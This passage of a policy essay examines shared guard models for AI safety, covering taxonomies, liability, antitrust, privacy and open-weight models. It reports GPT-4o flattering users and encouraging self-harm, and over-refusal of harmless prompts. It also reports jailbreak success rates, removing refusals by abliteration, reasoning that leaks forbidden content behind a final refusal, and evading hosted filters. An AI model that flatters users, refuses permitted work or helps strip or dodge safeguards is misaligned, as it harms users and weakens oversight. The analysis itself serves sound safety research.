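The number of categories is a poor measure of how strict a taxonomy is. OpenAI's 13 categories cover only six subjects, most of them split by severity or type. Llama Guard 3 uses an earlier MLCommons list of 13 and adds one category for the misuse of code tools, so its taxonomy is fairly easy to compare with MLCommons's.

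Moving between the others takes more thought. A provider that replaced Nemotron with Llama Guard 3 would lose its category for swearing, and one making the opposite switch would have to decide whether to block content labelled "needs caution". Even categories with the same name can differ, since one list may count a novel's description of a murder as violence and another may exempt fiction.

A common taxonomy would make guard models easier to compare and replace, but every disagreement about a category would then affect the whole industry. Hartmann and colleagues want the people most affected by a definition to help write it, and the maintainer to record continuing disagreement instead of averaging it away. This is sensible for hate speech, where the target of a remark and a bystander may read it differently, but it matters less for content such as instructions for making nerve gas.

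### Sharing the engine but not the rules

Providers can avoid much of this dispute if they share a guard model that takes a written policy as input, and each provider writes its own policy. ROOST calls this "bring your own policy". The maintainer improves the model's ability to apply rules, and each provider remains responsible for its own rules.

Writing the rules is hard, even for experienced teams. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026), OpenAI published six policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and similar models. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media, which advises families on media, and everyone.ai helped shape the policies. Anyone can edit or translate them, or contribute others, through the ROOST Model Community.

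A homework app for 14-year-olds might adopt all six policies unchanged. A storytelling app for older teenagers might allow some romantic roleplay and keep the rules on dangerous challenges. Both could run the same weights without needing each other's agreement. OpenAI encourages this kind of adaptation. It describes the policies as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and they don't include everything in its internal policies.

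Many small companies will probably copy the text unchanged, because they downloaded it to avoid writing their own. OpenAI's choices would then become the usual rules for teenagers on many services, without anyone having agreed to that. This may still be an improvement, since Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says many developers currently start from scratch. But the wording of the default policy would matter enough that people outside OpenAI should review it.

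Hartmann and colleagues object that guard models that take a policy as a prompt leave the definition of harm to whoever writes the prompt, and that developers keep no better track of prompt versions than they did of model versions. To reproduce a verdict, a provider would need the exact policy text as well as the guard model's version and settings. Updating the guard model can also change its verdicts under the same policy, because the new version may apply a word like "graphic" to different content. A maintainer could test each new version on the most popular shared policies and publish the verdicts that changed.

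### Content cartels

Social media companies have argued over shared rules for longer than AI companies have. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) uses "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or users without adequate oversight. Douek is partly concerned with how these arrangements grow. Platforms began with a shared database of fingerprints of child abuse images, which are fairly easy to define. They initially resisted a similar database for terrorist content because governments disagree about who is a terrorist, but they announced one in 2016. Cooperation then spread to foreign influence campaigns, and politicians and researchers proposed extending it to deepfakes and hate speech.

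Mistakes happened even in the easiest category. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation added a Scorpions album cover to its database. British internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, which also prevented most people in the UK from editing Wikipedia at all.

Douek suggests that Perspective could also make platforms more alike, since a tool trained on one company's data can carry its biases to others. Stanford CIS's *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database* quotes a blunter criticism from the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who calls the terrorism database a "totally opaque, really powerful system" that applies rules that aren't the law.

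There are good replies to the cartel charge. Douek herself thinks some cooperation is necessary, because competition between platforms doesn't solve problems such as harassment or disinformation. James Grimmelmann, reviewing her essay for Jotwell, adds that bans on truly bad actors have to apply everywhere, or they will move to the most permissive platform. Tech Policy Press' *Platform convergence and the limits of technical solutions to counter online hate* shares the worry about giving a few actors too much power over speech, but points to live-streamed terrorism, where speed can matter, as a case where cooperation helps. In VOX-Pol's *The Terrorist Content Analytics Platform and Transparency by Design*, the developers of a separate database of terrorist content explain how they built it to address the charge.

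For guard models, the criticism is weaker when providers share the model but not the policy. If ten companies use gpt-oss-safeguard with ten policies, they haven't agreed on what to forbid. The criticism applies fully to a hosted service with one taxonomy and one threshold, because a user it refuses may have nowhere else to go. In slides for a talk, Douek says shared databases should include transparency, oversight, ways to correct mistakes, and limits on expansion. Limits on expansion are the easiest to forget with a guard model. Somebody has to find an image before its fingerprint can be added to a database, but a maintainer can add a whole new category of forbidden speech by writing one paragraph of policy. The maintainer's charter could require a public proposal and a vote before any new category takes effect.

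### When the state writes the list

China sets the rules at the national level. Its cybersecurity standards committee published basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and harming the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

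Under the requirements, a provider's classifiers should cover all 31 risks, and its list of blocked keywords should have at least 10,000 entries. In testing, the AI model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by blocking everything that sounds political.

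An official list makes it easier to share a guard model within one country. A vendor can train a model for the 31 risks once and sell it to every provider that needs to meet the standard. The list also makes a single worldwide guard model less plausible, because providers elsewhere have no reason to block criticism of the Chinese state. Hartmann and colleagues observe that the duties European and British laws impose on platforms presuppose that someone can measure harmful content. But those laws don't give AI providers a comparable list. If more governments write detailed lists, shared engines with separate national policies will probably be the only guard models that can be used in several countries.

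### Liability and antitrust

If a shared guard model allowed a request that led to serious harm, the victim would most likely sue the company whose AI answered it, since the victim could identify that company. The company might then try to recover its losses from the guard model's maintainer, but it would have little chance if the model were free software. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard comes "as is" under the Apache 2.0 licence, without a warranty. A paid service could accept some liability in its contract and would presumably charge for it.

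Using a common guard model might help a provider show that it took reasonable care, but it wouldn't be conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court ruled that following common industry practice doesn't necessarily amount to reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a court could find that a provider should have added checks of its own, or that a provider with no safeguard should have installed a free one. It is still unclear how courts will apply such principles to AI. Wrongly blocked users are less likely to sue than people harmed by content a safeguard missed, so fear of liability will tend to push providers towards stricter thresholds.

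Competition law is a more immediate concern for companies that cooperate. If rivals agree not to offer a certain kind of roleplay, for example, they are arguably agreeing to limit their products. Sharing a tool carries less risk if each company chooses its own settings. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The lawyer Evan Miller largely agrees. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection.

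Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The proposal was part of an annual defence bill by mid-September, though Claims Journal rated the chances of any AI measure passing before the end of the year as slim. The exemption would help companies pool examples for a biosecurity classifier, but it wouldn't obviously cover a joint policy on hate speech or teenagers' body image, where the companies' rules differ most and an agreement would be most controversial.

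### What the operator learns about users

A hosted guard model receives some of the most private text that people write, including questions about illness, debt and suicide. An operator serving many providers could also link one person's messages across companies if the providers sent account details with the messages. Grimmelmann warns in Jotwell that shared moderation can turn into surveillance when platforms decide they need to know what their users do elsewhere.

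Better accuracy may require more of this information. Perspective judged each piece of text alone, so it mistook quoted or reclaimed insults for real ones. Hartmann and colleagues want its successor to consider who is speaking, to whom, and what came before. They acknowledge that this would mean holding more personal data, often about the people a leak would hurt most.

Providers that don't run the weights themselves can still screen their traffic locally and send out only what looks suspicious, without names or account numbers. In the earlier example of 100 harmful conversations in 10 million, the outside operator would receive only about 10,000 conversations. But nearly all of these would come from people who had done nothing wrong, and many would concern the subjects people least want to share.

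Deleting the text as soon as possible limits the damage from a leak, but the maintainer needs real examples for retraining and appeals. A provider could ask users who appeal for permission to pass on their conversation. The maintainer would get only the mistakes that people noticed and agreed to share, so it would still need synthetic examples of other mistakes.

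## What would shared safeguards change for models that anyone can download?

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether any outside check runs with it. A developer can publish a guard model with the weights and recommend using both, but someone who downloads only the weights still has a working model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as very valuable to release alongside open weights, but trivial for anyone who has the model to disable.

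The developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded, either. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

### Three places to run the same weights

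On a private machine, the owner has to install the guard model and can delete it. The guard model also uses memory and slows responses. Someone who wants help with a crime won't install it. A school that runs a model for its pupils might install it, and it would work there because the pupils don't control the machine.

A host is a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. It can put a guard model in front of every customer, offer one as an option, or do neither. Many people have to use a host, because the largest models don't fit on ordinary computers. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, according to 0DIN's *DeepSeek R1*. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each can hold.

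The third setting is an application that another company builds on a host's service, such as a tutoring app. The app's developer decides whether to add a guard model on top of whatever the host runs, and the app's users have no say. On Meta's own hosting service, for example, developers can send text to a guard model based on Llama Guard, but they have to build this separate call into their software, according to Meta's *Moderations*.

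The extra cost is small in the two hosted settings. Together AI lists *Llama Guard 4 12B* at $0.20 per million tokens. If an app handled a million exchanges a month and the guard model read 2,000 tokens for each, including its own instructions, the bill would be $400 a month. Engineering work and wrongly blocked customers would probably cost the developer more.

### DeepSeek's R1 with and without its outer checks

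People who download DeepSeek's R1 model don't get the external checks that protect the company's own chat service. DeepSeek measured the difference these checks make by testing R1 with and without them, though the model dates from January 2025 and is long out of date. The research appeared in *Nature*, and Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes DeepSeek as the first major AI developer to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks.

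*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the checks work. After each turn, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 writes an analysis and lists any standards the answer breaks, and the system uses V3's output to decide whether to retract the answer.

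For its test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. It then combined questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe, safe or a refusal. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the first two.

| | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
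| Plain questions, R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain questions, R1 with checks | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, R1 alone | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, R1 with checks | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

On plain questions, the checks removed about 17 unsafe answers in every 100 and about 5 safe ones. Under jailbreaks, nearly all of the protection came from outside the model. But R1 was an extreme case. Qwen2.5, another downloadable model, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreaks, and V3 without checks did so for 36.4%, so a developer can make a model that resists jailbreaks much better than R1 even without outside checks.

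DeepSeek designed both the checks and the test. The test's jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, so an attacker who studied the keyword list might get past the checks more often. With the checks on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions, perhaps because long jailbreaks contain more of the keywords. The questions all concerned risky subjects, so the results don't show how often the system would block ordinary customers.

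DeepSeek advises companies that deploy R1 to build something similar. It published the review prompt in full but only described the keyword list. Its reviewer, V3, is also built on the same very large base model as R1, so a small company would struggle to run both. A shared guard model with a few billion parameters would help such a company. The company would probably also want to rewrite DeepSeek's standards, which forbid teaching people to get around network restrictions and glorifying "counter-mainstream culture".

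### Open models in 2026

More recent tests cover much more capable models. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

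CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on servers it controlled, with no added safeguards, as a private user would. CAISI tested the American models with their makers' external classifiers switched on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added public jailbreaks. But it never refused in 10 longer tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

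These results compare what a downloader gets with what a paying customer gets, but they don't isolate the effect of the external classifiers. They also show the downloaded model at its safest, because CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. CAISI notes that users can remove those refusals by abliteration, which edits the model's weights to suppress them. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with their safeguards already trained away are available to download.

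Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed within weeks. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network with no active defenders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights.

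A study for the cloud company Ubicloud tried to measure how open models hold up against an attacker who adapts. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares three open models without guardrails to Claude Opus 4.8, first on public benchmarks and then against an AI agent that kept inventing new attacks. Scores are out of 100, and higher is safer:

| Model | Public benchmarks | Adaptive attacks |
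|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 |

Ubicloud credits most of the gap to the safeguards around Claude but calls this an interpretation. It didn't test the idea directly by putting a guard model in front of the open models. Each model faced only 60 to 64 attacks, and the attacking agent chose them separately for each model. Ubicloud also recommends training a separate guard model for each open model, which would defeat the purpose of sharing one, but it didn't test that recommendation either.

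In several of the successful attacks, the model's final answer was a refusal, but its reasoning contained the forbidden material. A guard model that checks only the final answer would miss these attacks. A host can also check the reasoning or withhold it, but someone running the model privately sees everything it writes.

### The same biology questions for 52 models

The widest comparison of open and closed models comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran each of 542 prompts ten times on 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, 398 of which ask for hazardous information that a model should not give the general public. The other 144 are harmless, though many come close to dangerous subjects.

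The share of hazardous prompts that a model refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%:

| Model | Weights | Hazardous prompts refused |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May 2026) | Closed | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

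No open model refused half of the hazardous prompts. Some closed models, including two of Anthropic's, did no better, so keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, but it does let the developer add them later. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts, up 28 percentage points from May. The model itself produced all of the refusals in May, but almost all of those in July were blocks by the service around it. Its answers to the harmless prompts barely changed.

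This is encouraging evidence for external safeguards in biology, although these prompts are direct requests for dangerous information, unlike the tasks on which LatchBio's six guard models did badly. People who run an open-weight model privately would get an improvement like Gemini's only if they installed the safeguards themselves.

Hosted protection can also get weaker. In the same repeat test, GPT-5.5's refusals of hazardous prompts fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. SecureBio now runs the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7's refusals fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November. Over one week, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes both changes to blocks by the surrounding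 service. Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 left more than four in ten harmless prompts unanswered, which is a serious drawback of strict external checks.

A person refused by one model can ask another, which Marshall and colleagues call "model shopping". They counted a question as answered if a model refused it in no more than six of ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Four leading closed models together answered about 60% in July, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. If all four companies had used a guard model as strict as Claude's safeguards, shopping among their models would have been nearly useless, but DeepSeek-V3.1 would still have answered 95% of the questions.

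Those answers may be wrong or too vague to use, because the test records only whether a model gave substantive information. Open models also trail the best closed ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the gap at about four months and concludes that even the most robust closed-model safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. In UK AISI's tests of narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model four months older.

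SecureBio's conclusion is a little too strong. A safeguard that holds back a new capability for four months gives defenders time to prepare, as the UK institute points out. Four months may be long enough to fix a serious software flaw, but it is far too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

### Can hosts act as a checkpoint?

Hosts look like a natural place for a shared safeguard, since a few large companies serve many open models. A host can also put a new guard model in front of an old model whose developer has lost interest in it, leaving the old model's weights unchanged.

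Some hosts already filter by default. Microsoft applies default safety settings to every model in its Foundry service except audio models, according to its guide for the classic version of the service. For catalogue models rented through its serverless service, it turns on content filters in four harm categories. According to Microsoft, the default settings for its Azure OpenAI service cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection. They have no separate category for biology or cyberattacks, and customers can configure all of them.

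Together AI announced in *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) that customers could add Llama Guard to any of more than 100 open models by including one extra setting in a request. Customers who left out the setting got no Llama Guard check. The company doesn't offer the newer Llama Guard 4 on its serverless service, so customers there have to choose a different guard model or run Llama Guard 4 some other way.

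These defaults suit everyday harms better than catastrophic ones. Hosts could agree on a narrow shared minimum for weapons and leave everything else to customers. They could also ask developers for results on a common test before listing a model. Some developers already publish such results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that a new model refused 64.6% of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

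Users can avoid a host's safeguards by running the same weights elsewhere. Suppose hosts that carry 80% of a model's traffic all use a guard model with 95% recall (these figures are invented). If harmful requests were spread like other traffic, the guard model would stop 76% of them. If half of the harmful requests at those hosts moved to unfiltered hosts or private machines, it would stop only 38% of all harmful requests. A host that filters strictly could also lose legitimate customers to one that doesn't, so a voluntary minimum standard would be hard to maintain.

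A user can also rent bare servers and install the weights there, much as CAISI did for its tests. The server company supplies only computing power and doesn't normally read what customers type into their own software. A rule for companies that sell access to models wouldn't cover this route. It would still apply when people use those companies because they lack the skill or money to set up a large model themselves, and these people may be the ones who most need the model's help.

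### Licences and European rules

Licences do little to make anyone run a guard model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and invited users to "distill & commercialize freely", as 0DIN records. The MIT licence requires users to keep the copyright notice but imposes no safety duties. Apache 2.0, the licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, doesn't require a guard model either. Meta's Llama licences forbid a list of harmful uses but let users decide how to prevent them.

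A developer could require in its licence that every host run a particular guard model. Large hosts would probably comply, because the developer could identify them and sue. A private user could ignore the condition with little risk of being caught.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and Marshall and colleagues note that these have applied since August 2025. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, whether or not they publish the weights.

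The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Developers who follow it should use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, taking into account how they release it. Its examples include filtering inputs and outputs, filtering the training data, releasing the model in stages, and giving other companies tools to reduce the risks. A developer could therefore count a free guard model toward compliance. But it would have trouble arguing that the guard model is robust for people who download the weights, since they can leave it out.

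### Cheaper safety or false comfort?

A shared guard model makes a responsible release much cheaper for a small developer. The developer can test its own model together with the guard model, publish suitable settings, and give every tutoring app or customer-service bot a reasonable starting point. Otherwise, each company that builds on the developer's model has to assemble something like DeepSeek's system or go without. Most people who use an open model through such an app are not trying to attack it, and the guard model would protect them from much of the sexual content, abuse and dangerous advice that the model alone might produce.

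The same guard model can make an unsafe release look safe. If a developer reported only R1's 4.3% with the guard and not its 85.9% without it, a regulator or journalist might think that jailbreaks were nearly solved, even though everyone who downloaded the model would have the version with the higher figure. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. A better shared classifier can help platforms find those images, but it can't stop someone from making them at home.

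How much credit a guard model deserves depends on the harm. If an app might give a teenager bad advice about dieting, the guard model deserves much of the credit for preventing it, because the app's developer controls the guard model, not the teenager. For biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, the relevant user is someone willing to remove the guard model. Model developers should therefore decide whether to release weights by testing the model without a guard model, including versions that testers have retrained to remove its refusals. They can report results with a guard model separately, for companies that will use one.

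Releasing a model in stages helps with that decision. A developer can first offer the model as a hosted service with external checks, and watch how people misuse it before publishing the weights. Moonshot left about 11 days between the two steps for Kimi K3. In that time, government testers found that its safeguards didn't prevent attempts at cyberattacks, but there was little time left to act on the finding.

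### Safeguards inside the weights

GovAI separates safeguards that change the model, such as filtering its training data, from those that control its deployment, such as monitoring and access control. Only the first kind stays with a downloaded model. It includes trained refusals, which are easy to remove. Filtering the training data is meant to be harder to undo, because a model that never learned a subject can't simply be told to answer questions about it.

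Casper and colleagues review several recent experiments in which removing documents about biological risks before training greatly reduced the model's knowledge of them. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A different team found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure why results differ.

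Filtering training data seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. It does much less to reduce toxic language or a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. It is also a poor fit for cybersecurity, because defenders need most of the knowledge that attackers do. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean starting again.

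A determined user can also get around filtering by training the missing knowledge back in or giving the model a document that contains it. Some researchers are developing training methods that make a model resist such retraining, but Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is to make this so slow and expensive that fewer people manage it.

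Shared classifiers could also help before a model is trained. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous biological material from training data. A small developer could do this by running a shared classifier once on the training documents, instead of on every user's message afterwards. People who downloaded the model would get some of the benefit without having to install anything. But the classifier would have to be better than the ones LatchBio tested. A filter that misclassified an Ebola diagnostic test as a weapon would keep ordinary medical knowledge out of the model, and changing a threshold after training would not correct that.
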